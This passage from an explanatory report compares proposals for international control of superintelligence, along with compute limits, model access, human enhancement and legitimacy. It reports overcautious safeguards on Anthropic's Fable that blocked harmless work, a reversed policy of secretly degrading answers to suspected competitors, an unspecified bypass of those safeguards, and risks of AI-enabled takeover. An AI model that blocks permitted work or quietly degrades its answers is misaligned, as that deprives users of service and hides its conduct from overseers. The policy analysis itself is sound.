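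The agreement has no expiry date, and the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls against misuse. Another possible condition is a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously, so the halt might end with the creation of something like MAGIC.

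Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't currently have the will to do this, and describe six stages that could lead up to it. In November 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which resembles part of the second stage. But neither government has shown any interest in the ban on larger models that is part of the third stage.

### Would the agreement lower the risk of dictatorship?

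Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could help authoritarian governments. They think the parts most open to abuse are the centralisation of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that the current path carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". On that path, they say, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, giving perhaps one to ten people a decisive strategic advantage and leaving few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. They argue that the agreement would prevent this and give the world time to develop better institutions.

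Scher and colleagues also point out that governments already have similar powers. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts what nuclear researchers publish. They suggest limiting abuse by sharing control among several countries, defining each power narrowly and being transparent.

The best argument for their claim is that an abusive Council would not have a superintelligence, so it would still depend on human soldiers, inspectors and officials. The two countries in charge are also rivals, and either could block the other's proposals. A chief executive with sole control of a superintelligence might face neither obstacle.

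The estimate of one to ten people is less convincing, because Scher and colleagues don't explain how they reached it. It also applies only if a company keeps control, but governments might intervene, or several companies might reach superintelligence at about the same time. Even assuming that somebody solves alignment, Torges puts the chance of control by fewer than 25 people at 23%, so this is a serious danger but not the most likely outcome.

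This claim is also in tension with their pessimism about alignment. A lower chance of alignment means a higher risk of extinction on the current path, but a lower risk of human dictatorship. If the chance that superintelligence arrives and is aligned were only 20%, Torges's figure would imply a chance of a little under 5% that a tiny group ends up in control.

The agreement's own risk would accumulate for as long as it lasted. If it had a 1% chance each year of turning into a permanent dictatorship, the chance over thirty years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the comparison could go either way. Scher and colleagues give no estimate for the agreement, so they haven't shown that its risk is lower, let alone far lower.

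The agreement also has weaker safeguards than their reply suggests. Control would be multilateral only in that two governments would share it, and one of them is already authoritarian. Those two could amend the agreement for every member without anyone else's consent. Their rivalry would make it hard for either to use the system against the other, but would not stop them from using it together against smaller countries.

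The powers might not stay narrow either. Each country would have an agency to monitor people working near the banned subjects and punish those who broke the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so the monitoring could start small. But the technical body could widen the definition of banned research, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A government could also use the rules as a pretext to harass a scientist it disliked. The agreement protects people who report violations, but it specifies no recourse for a scientist targeted this way.

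Surveillance might have to expand even if everyone acted in good faith. Scher and colleagues warn that better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If some research continued despite the ban, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and eventually perhaps home computers, which Scher and colleagues would find morally undesirable. They also assume that inspectors can focus on training because people can't do much to advance superintelligence merely by running existing models. They made that judgement in August 2025, and it is much less plausible now. If inspectors also had to control how people use AI, the surveillance would be more invasive.

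Existing surveillance programmes offer little reassurance. Scher and colleagues say elsewhere that precedents show a government can do something, but not that it will work well. Precedents also don't show that it will be safe.

Finally, the agreement postpones the danger of a superintelligent dictatorship until the ban ends. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders could require a solution to concentrated power before lifting it. The delay would be very valuable if they found one, but otherwise the world would run the risks of the ban and then face the original risk anyway. Their claim is therefore plausible for a fairly short halt that governments use to build better institutions, but doubtful for one that lasts decades. Either way, the agreement could be worth having if it prevented extinction, which is its main purpose.

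### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan for a body that would build superintelligence is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, who also published it as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial rather than military purposes.

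Nine democracies would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries could join later, including China. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join.

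Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it could get far enough ahead to pause for a few months at dangerous moments. Countries outside the project could share in the profits and buy access to some models if they agreed not to compete. Those that refused would lose all trade in AI.

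MacAskill admits that this would probably bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control over its development is worth it. Scher and colleagues would consider that reckless. They think even a five-year pause might be too short to solve alignment, so a lead of a few months would be nearly useless. The choice between the two designs depends mainly on how hard alignment is. The faster project might have enough time if researchers can solve alignment in months with help from early AGI, but it would be a disaster if alignment takes decades.

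The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone, but it would need support from other founders for major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it. Forethought argues that influence over a few decisions would give the other countries most of the benefits of an international project. Limiting their influence in this way would also make the plan easier for the United States to accept and prevent bureaucratic delays.

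Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single one, partly because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, and most of the founding countries are unlikely to have such leaders at the same time. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be less than 0.1%. But these chances are not independent, since the same political movements can spread through many countries. The protection also applies only to decisions on which the founders have to agree. On questions that the United States could settle alone, the chance that a would-be dictator was deciding would still be 10%.

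Secrecy would be very strict, as in MAGIC, to stop other countries from stealing the model and to restrain the United States. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use the whole model unless most founders consented. The founders would also have switches to shut down the data centres.

The charter would be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This is the clearest deadline in any of the four designs, but it might come too late. If the project gained a decisive strategic advantage within those five years, whoever controlled the project could dictate the permanent arrangement.

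MacAskill concedes more about power than Hausenloy and colleagues do. He says his plan would let the United States entrench its dominance in AI, and he calls the choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. He defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries any real say. A UN-led project would be more legitimate, but he fears that disputes in the Security Council would paralyse it, a problem the Baruch Plan's supporters also faced. He worries that, compared with well-regulated private companies, his project might concentrate power too much, make worse decisions and be too bureaucratic, but he still tentatively prefers it.

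### The four designs compared

| | AI Nanny | MAGIC | 2025 draft agreement | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founders** | Leading governments, or one developer acting alone | A treaty coalition, perhaps led by the US and China | The US and China | The US and eight other democracies |
| **Exclusive power** | Stops any technology that threatens its goals | Develops advanced AI | Permits or forbids large training runs; builds nothing | Develops advanced AI through contractors |
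| **Who decides** | The AI | Not specified | The US and China, by consensus | The US on most matters; founders together on major ones |
| **Secrecy** | Open development, then surveillance of everyone | Extreme, even towards members | Open to the US and China, mostly closed to the public | Very strict; founders share the encrypted model |
| **End** | Cedes control to a smarter AI within 200 years | No date | No date; lasts until superintelligence seems safe | New charter within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |
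| **Concession about power** | Builders could hide an override | None about abuse by the consortium | Governments could abuse monitoring and research controls | Entrenches US dominance; unjust to most of the world |

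## Deciding who gets advanced AI and human enhancement

An authority over superintelligence would have to decide who may build advanced AI and who may use it. If it also controlled enhancement, it would have to decide who may become smarter or live longer. Most proposals for controlling AI rely on restricting computer chips, which are expensive and come from only a few factories. Enhancement doesn't depend on any similarly scarce product. Gene editing needs only ordinary laboratory equipment, so an authority would have to monitor laboratories and clinics instead.

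### Limits on chips and training

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the most precise rules for AI. It limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI, since more operations generally produce a more capable one. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. For a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit all the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit was strict even by 2025 standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, so the agreement would have forbidden that run.

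By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. People could keep using them, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The public would therefore have roughly the same AI as when the agreement began, and nobody could legally have anything much better.

A second rule would require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would have 120 days to register larger groups and move them if necessary. Inspectors could install cameras, measure how much power the chips used, or rerun some of the work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

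Access would also depend on where people live. Normally, member countries could buy AI chips from one another but could not sell them to other countries. Scher and colleagues intend this as an incentive to join.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training much easier to enforce. Suppose someone keeps 16 H100s at home, as the agreement allows, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the chip's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Together the chips would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and reach 10²² operations in about 18 days. Reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years.

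Scher and colleagues calculate that the same chips could train a model that requires approval in 7.3 days and a banned one in two years. They assume that the owner uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but roughly twice as fast, and gets 50% of the maximum speed. Under either set of assumptions, the owner could quickly train a model without the required approval, but would need years to train a banned one.

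Someone with more hidden chips could train an AI faster. Ten such groups of chips working together could in principle reach 10²⁴ operations in six months instead of five years, so the agreement also restricts research on how to train a single AI across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but might struggle to find groups of fewer than 100.

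### How better algorithms weaken the limits

These limits apply to computation, but the danger comes from ability, and better algorithms produce more ability from the same computation. Scher and colleagues use a March 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ after *n* years.

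At that rate, the number of operations needed to train a given model falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A model that was illegal when the agreement began would then take 10²² operations, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in 18 days without reporting it. To limit ability as tightly as before, the authority would have to lower the number of chips allowed without reporting from 16 to about five after one year, and to one after two and a half years.

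The rate could be quite different now, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors might not discover such an advance until somebody had used it.

Scher and colleagues would ban most research on better algorithms for this reason. The original limits could stay in place if the ban worked perfectly, but if it worked only partly, officials would have to keep lowering them, and the director-general would routinely use the thirty-day emergency powers.

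Officials would also keep a list of approved training techniques, and developers could use only those techniques in training runs above 10²² operations. They would decide which research was harmless, which to monitor and which to prohibit. The Executive Council could cap the world's production of AI chips.

Officials could grant exceptions even for training runs above the upper limit. A hospital that wanted to train a large model to read scans might get an exception, while a university that wanted to train an equally large model to study language might not. A drug company would not know whether it qualified until officials classified its project. Each decision might be sensible, but together they would give officials a lot of power over which industries benefit from AI.

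Governments might also apply looser rules to themselves. The agreement allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept, but admit it could seem unfair. It would also weaken checks on organisations that have some of the strongest reasons to cheat.

### Who may use the strongest models today

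Nobody enforces limits like these at present. The closest equivalent is an AI company deciding who may use its strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model, which the company released in November 2026. Anyone can pay to use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

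If the safeguards flag a question to Fable, a less capable model usually answers it. This is meant to stop people from misusing Fable to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

The best argument for this system is that it lets far more people use the model. Without safeguards, a company would have to choose between giving dangerous abilities to everyone and restricting the whole model to a small group. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a model of this class, because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A company that runs the model on its own computers can also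 improve the safeguards or cut off an attacker, which it couldn't do if it had published the weights.

But safeguards also stop harmless work. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious when it launched the model in June. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but that could still mean almost five million of every 100 million sessions. In August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but it still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had evidently concluded that most of the blocks were unnecessary. Virologists who study how to prevent pandemics still had to ask for special access.

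A government can overrule the company. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied. An American official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

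The letter cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique used to find only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent, fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

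The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic brought the models back with a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The order may have improved safety slightly, but hundreds of millions of people lost access for more than two weeks because of a letter that gave them no reasons.

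Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to private gatekeepers more generally. In his essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can work with the best AI only if a few companies let them. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons and that wanting to centralise access is reasonable, but he thinks good intentions can't replace a system of government.

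Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen the model's answers when someone seemed to be using it to train a competing AI. The company reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make the decision. The secrecy also made the policy harder to challenge, because users who don't know they are getting worse answers have no reason to complain.

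Konwinski also argues that wider access would make AI safer, because medicine and aviation improved when many people could look for mistakes. He proposes a research commons, paid for by governments, charities and companies, that would give independent scientists large computers and the best models. This would help with research, but somebody would still have to decide who could join. The commons might make that decision more fairly than a company would, but Konwinski doesn't explain how it would turn away a skilled biologist with bad intentions.

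Competition currently limits both the power of AI companies and the effectiveness of their safeguards. If Anthropic refuses a customer or an attacker, they can try OpenAI, Google or a model with published weights. A single authority could remove those alternatives. Its safeguards would then prevent more misuse, but a scientist it refused by mistake would have nowhere else to go.

### Early plans for improving humanity

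Plans to combine human enhancement with world government are much older than modern AI. *Cosmos-politanism*, by the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, traces them in a history of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology. Several British scientists between the world wars expected science to transform both the human body and the political order.

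One of them, the physicist J. D. Bernal, published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929. He imagined people replacing most of their bodies with machinery and linking their brains together. He thought that scientists might gradually become the government and that humanity might split into two species. The unaltered people could remain on Earth in a "human zoo", so well managed that they would not know they were in one.

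In 1946 the biologist Julian Huxley, who later popularised the word "transhumanism", became the first director-general of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. He wanted UNESCO to help prepare the world for political unity. He also wanted it to study eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, though he recognised that a radical eugenic policy was politically impossible at the time.

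In the 1990s, many transhumanists rejected this kind of planning. The extropians, a largely Californian movement, wanted individuals to transform themselves in a free market. According to Bell and Taillandier, Bostrom and others who worry about human extinction later revived the idea of global control. Transhumanists have disagreed about central control for decades, so an interest in enhancement doesn't imply support for it.

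### Three arguments for global rules on enhancement

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues that unregulated competition could eliminate what makes life worth living. He imagines uploads, digital copies of human minds, which could evolve extremely fast because they could copy themselves in minutes.

In one scenario, uploads delegate more and more of their thinking to efficient software modules until nothing conscious remains, although the economy continues to grow. In another, they stay conscious but do nothing except work. Art, humour and play may have survived partly because they let people show off their abilities, and could disappear if there were easier ways to demonstrate those abilities.

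Bostrom thinks only a singleton could reliably stop ruthless competitors from outnumbering people who make time for music and friendship. If one country protected these people, competitors elsewhere could spend the same time working and still outnumber them eventually. A singleton could tax the competitors everywhere and subsidise more worthwhile ways of life. It would not have to plan each person's life or forbid all variety.

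This is a fairly good argument for global rules about digital minds that can multiply without limit, but a poor one for urgent control of gene editing. Human generations last about 25 years, so a country that noticed a harmful trend among its children would have decades to respond.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are more worried about the present. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and they feel less responsible for harm they cause together with many others. These habits are dangerous in a world with nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and climate change.

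They also point out that it is usually easier to cause great harm than to do equally great good. As technology improves, more people will be able to make worthwhile life on Earth permanently impossible. Suppose each person with this ability has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. The annual risk is about 0.1% with a thousand such people and about 63% with a million (1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰).

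Persson and Savulescu therefore want research on moral enhancement, meaning drugs or other biological methods that make people more altruistic and fair. They would combine it with moral education and also accept more surveillance. In an earlier article, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), they argued that safe and effective moral enhancement should be obligatory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it.

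The same invented numbers show why they consider making treatment compulsory. If everyone took a treatment that made each person ten times less likely to attack, the risk would fall from 63% to about 9.5%. If only half took it, the risk would still be about 42%, and higher if the most dangerous people were the ones who refused.

No such treatment exists. The hormone oxytocin, which Persson and Savulescu discuss, has made people more trusting in some experiments, but it may also make them favour their own group, which is one of the faults moral enhancement is meant to correct. Persson and Savulescu also recognise that the people who develop moral enhancement and decide how to use it would have the same moral weaknesses as everyone else.

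The philosopher John Harris, who supports most other kinds of enhancement, argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that good actions have moral value only if people are free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that a person with stronger sympathy is no less free than someone who is naturally kind. Their reply is reasonable for a treatment that a person chooses but less convincing for one that a government imposes, since officials would have to define morality before they could enhance it. An obligatory programme would also fail if dangerous people could escape it by moving abroad, though Persson and Savulescu do not call for a single world authority.

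Allen Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane worry instead that useful technology will reach too few people. In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2011), they propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, modelled partly on the World Trade Organization. It would aim to spread inventions, including enhancements, when their slow spread left poor people severely deprived or allowed others to dominate them.

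The institute would mostly use rewards. It could offer prizes and grants for inventions that help the poor, or longer patents to companies that make their products widely available. If a company still kept an important invention from people who needed it, the institute could authorise others to make it and compensate the owner.

This proposal requires much less trust than the others. The institute could increase access but could not forbid anyone from using an enhancement, so a corrupt director could do only limited damage. For the same reason, the institute could not stop a dangerous enhancement. Overriding patents would also achieve little if the inventor kept the method secret or only a few surgeons knew how to perform the operation.

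### What the WHO and UNESCO can actually do

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. Children edited as embryos can pass the changes on to their own children. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded by forming an expert committee, which published *Human Genome Editing: A Framework for Governance* in 2021.

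The framework advises governments and research institutions on how to regulate every kind of human genome editing, including possible enhancement uses. The committee also recommended that the WHO maintain an international registry of clinical trials and create a way to report illegal or unsafe research. But the WHO can't license a clinic, inspect a laboratory without permission or punish a scientist. A researcher who wants to hide an experiment can leave it out of the registry.

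UNESCO has even less direct control. In November 2025, its member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which covers devices that measure or change activity in the brain and nervous system, such as brain implants and headsets. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and advises against non-medical use in children and young people. It also warns employers against using the devices to monitor workers' productivity.

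Governments have to submit a UNESCO recommendation to their own authorities within a year, and UNESCO can ask them to report on what they have done. They don't have to change their laws. A company that sold brain implants to healthy teenagers would be going against the recommendation, but UNESCO could not fine the company or take the product off the market.

The WHO framework is somewhat more practical because it recommends specific tools for finding out what scientists are doing. Member states formally support the UNESCO recommendation, while an expert committee wrote the WHO framework. Neither gives an international body the power to decide who gets an enhancement.

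That power belongs to national governments. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* that 75 countries prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that no country expressly allowed it. Most countries with a policy had therefore reached similar conclusions without a world authority. But a wealthy customer needs only one country with no law or poor enforcement to get around these bans.

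### Enhancement as a right

Many liberals deny that an authority should distribute enhancements at all. In *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), Harris argues that citizens should be free to make their own choices unless these pose a real and serious danger to others. Adults don't need to prove to the state that they deserve glasses, education or a vaccine. If a pill safely improved memory, Harris would expect the government to explain why people should not have it.

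The researcher Anders Sandberg calls a similar right "morphological freedom", the freedom to change one's own body or leave it as it is. This would protect someone who wanted an implant that the government had banned, as well as someone who refused a mandatory moral treatment.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, argues in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that public health systems should provide safe enhancements to everyone, because a right to buy them may be worth little to people who can't afford them. Governments would still test treatments and regulate doctors, but they would not choose which kinds of people deserved enhancement. Broad access would also make it harder for a small enhanced elite to dominate everyone else.

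The argument is strongest for adults who choose treatments that mainly affect themselves, such as one that delays heart disease. It is weaker for height, since an extra five centimetres brings little social advantage if everyone else gains them too. It is weaker still for changes to embryos, because the children bear the risk of a choice their parents made. A liberal could consistently support a right to slower ageing and still want strict rules on heritable gene editing.

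Danger to others is the hardest case. Even Harris's principle would allow the state to restrict an enhancement that made it much easier to design a virus. The disagreement would then be about evidence, and an authority that controlled all the research could exaggerate the danger and no one could check.

### Gatekeepers who enhance themselves first

Anyone who controls a valuable technology may be tempted to keep the best of it. With human enhancement, doing so could also make the gatekeepers harder to judge or remove. Officials who improved their own memory and reasoning might become better at defending their decisions, spotting opponents' plans and persuading the people meant to supervise them.

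Enhanced officials might sincerely believe that enhancement had made them wiser. Outsiders could check some of their claims, as a patient can tell whether an operation worked without understanding the technique. But decisions whose results might take fifty years to appear would be much harder to judge. Outsiders would have to take the officials' word that the plan was good, and the officials could dismiss any objection as a failure to understand. Even if the officials really were more capable, that alone would not give them the right to rule.

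Enhancement could also change what the officials wanted. A treatment might make them calmer and more patient but less sympathetic to people who had not received it. They would be evaluating the change with the judgement it had altered, so they might approve of it whether or not it was an improvement.

Longer lives would slow the replacement of rulers even if nobody became more intelligent. Suppose 15 commissioners hold office for life and serve for 20 years on average. A seat becomes vacant about every 16 months, and eight seats, a majority, change hands in about 11 years. If a treatment extends average service to 100 years, a seat becomes vacant only every six or seven years, and replacing a majority takes more than half a century. Fixed terms would solve this problem, as long as the commissioners could not abolish them.

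Access to powerful AI could give officials many of the same advantages much sooner. That access can be revoked when an official loses the job, but the official would keep an edited genome or an extra fifty years of health. A surgeon could perhaps remove a brain implant, but forced removal would violate the same right over one's own body that liberals invoke against gatekeepers.

Biological enhancement of intelligence is currently far too weak to create such a ruling group. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score out of ten would raise IQ by only about 2.5 points on average. The child would also need decades to grow up and gain power. Drugs or implants for adults could work faster, and superintelligence might greatly speed up their development. An authority that controlled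 both superintelligence and enhancement would be the first to know of such a speedup.

One possible safeguard is to bar the gatekeepers from using an enhancement until it is available to the public. They would then have a personal reason to approve useful treatments quickly, and the public could still understand and replace them. They would also have a reason to approve risky treatments too soon, so the people who judge safety might need to be barred from ever using what they approve. These rules would be hard to maintain if foreign rivals or criminals were already enhancing themselves, because officials could argue that they needed the same abilities to do their jobs.

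## What could give such a body the right to rule

Superintelligence might give an authority the power to make everyone obey, but power alone does not give it the right to rule. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) also distinguishes having this right from being widely believed to have it. The difference could matter a lot, because an authority with superintelligent propagandists might convince almost everyone that it had the right to rule even if it did not.

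People have a reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules even when they dislike a particular one, just as club members do once they have agreed to the club's rules. Such an institution need not be perfectly just. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people disagree about what justice requires, so they would rarely agree on an institution if they supported only fully just ones. They need a lower standard that people with different moral views could share. An authority over superintelligence might try to meet such a standard by appealing to consent, good results, superior knowledge or emergency.

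### Consent of states or peoples

The simplest argument for the authority's right to rule is that states created it by treaty. Buchanan and Keohane think this is inadequate because many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights. A dictator who signs a treaty can't pass on a right to rule that he never had. Counting only the consent of democracies would help, but it would leave out everyone who lives under other governments.

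Consent also means little if refusing would be ruinous. Under MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", a country that rejected the project's terms would lose all trade in AI. If AI ran most of the world economy, a poor country would have little choice but to accept.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) write in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, would make consent nearly worthless as evidence that a deal was fair. They suggest that consent might count only if people had a qualified AI adviser of their own. But a single authority that controlled all superintelligence would presumably supply the advisers too.

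Many people would bear the risks without being asked. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but could die if superintelligence goes wrong. They conclude that she should get a share of the benefits if it goes well. That would be fairer to her, but compensating her for the risk would not mean she had given permission to impose it.

### Good results

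Perhaps an authority earns its right to rule by governing well. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a careful version of this idea, called the service conception of authority. He argues in *The Problem of Authority* that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by deciding for themselves. For example, parents already have a reason not to poison their children, so a regulator that is better than they are at judging which drugs are safe can have authority over them.

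This kind of authority varies by person and subject. A regulator may have no authority over a pharmacologist who knows more than it does. Raz also makes an exception where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, as it plausibly is when choosing whom to marry. A superintelligent authority might therefore have a right to give orders about engineered viruses but not about religion.

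Raz doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning, which makes his theory unusually favourable to AI. But people do need some way to judge the authority's record, and Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that judging it could become extremely difficult. A superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it. If it said it had prevented eleven pandemics, outsiders could confirm that none had occurred, but they couldn't confirm that any would have occurred without it.

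Rost thinks evaluating the authority leads to a regress, because people need good measures to evaluate it but might need its abilities to know whether the measures are good. This is more worrying for complicated aims like social trust than for simple ones. Anyone can count famines, so an authority with a narrow mandate to prevent them could build a record that people could check.

A second objection is that even an excellent record doesn't settle who should decide. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test doesn't capture when a democracy is legitimate. Suppose unelected officials replaced a parliament and passed slightly better laws. The officials seem to do better on Raz's test, but most citizens would feel they had lost something. Raz could reply that in matters of self-government, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, but that reply would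 also count against a superintelligent authority.

### Superior knowledge

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that someone should be in charge because they know best. Your doctor may know what you should eat, but can't order you to eat it. Himma makes a similar point against Raz in *Just 'cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he objects that people could reasonably disagree about who the experts are, so nobody can expect everyone to accept their rule.

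The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised what he called guardianship, the ancient idea that a specially qualified class should govern. He argued that guardians would need a practically impossible degree of knowledge and virtue, and that no identifiable group had ever shown it. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he applied this argument to nuclear strategists, whose technical knowledge of missiles did not qualify them to judge when it would be right to fire them.

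Rost observes that a superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have. It would still need virtue, and Estlund's objection would still apply. A human committee that controlled a superintelligence would have an even weaker claim to rule, because the expertise would belong to the machine, and access to that expertise wouldn't entitle the committee to make decisions for everyone else.

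### Pettit's objection to a benevolent master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. You are unfree if somebody could interfere in your life as they pleased, even if they never do. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave might live comfortably, but only as long as the master stays kind.

By this definition, a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would still dominate everyone who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Better results or more knowledge would not change this, because neither gives people control over the ruler. Pettit thinks a state avoids dominating its citizens only when they share control of it equally.

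The present world also does badly by the standard of non-domination. Nuclear powers can kill millions of foreigners who have no control over them, and a world with five superintelligent projects could leave most people just as exposed. The standard is therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for rejecting any one of them. A single authority would do worst by it if nobody outside the authority could resist.

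### A mixed standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane combine several tests because no simple one seems adequate. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), which criticises their approach, describes the result as a complex standard covering both how an institution decides and what it achieves. Under this standard, democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. It should respect basic human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and live up to its own procedures and goals. It should also give outsiders enough information to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge the goals themselves.

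MAGIC, the proposed international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, would be weakest on openness, since even its members would see little of its work. The 2025 draft agreement would give final control to the United States and China, so one of the two governments whose consent mattered most would be undemocratic. The Intelsat plan would have the consent of democracies, but outsiders would find it hard to challenge because of its strict secrecy.

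Meeting Buchanan and Keohane's standard might also not be enough, because they designed it for bodies like the World Trade Organization, which do not claim a monopoly on force and need states' consent for their major actions. An authority that could overpower its members should presumably have to meet a higher one.

### Rost's six tests

Rost considers an AI that is far more capable than any human institution but has authority only over a limited area, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Humans keep control of everything else, can override the AI, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes the AI at least tries to do its job, so any failures are not simply failures of alignment.

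| Test | What it requires | Rost's finding if an AI rules | If humans rule with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails; needs new theory | Fails if rulers can't explain the AI's advice |
| **Accountability** | The authority explains itself and faces sanctions | Depends on technical progress | Overseers may need comparable AI |
| **Corrigibility** | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress | Depends also on whether rulers will step down |
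| **Non-domination** | People can effectively contest its power | Fails; needs new theory | Fails unless others have comparable power |
| **Subsidiarity** | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Fails; better design might help | Same problem |
| **Resilience** | Society can cope if it breaks down | Fails; better design might help | Same problem |

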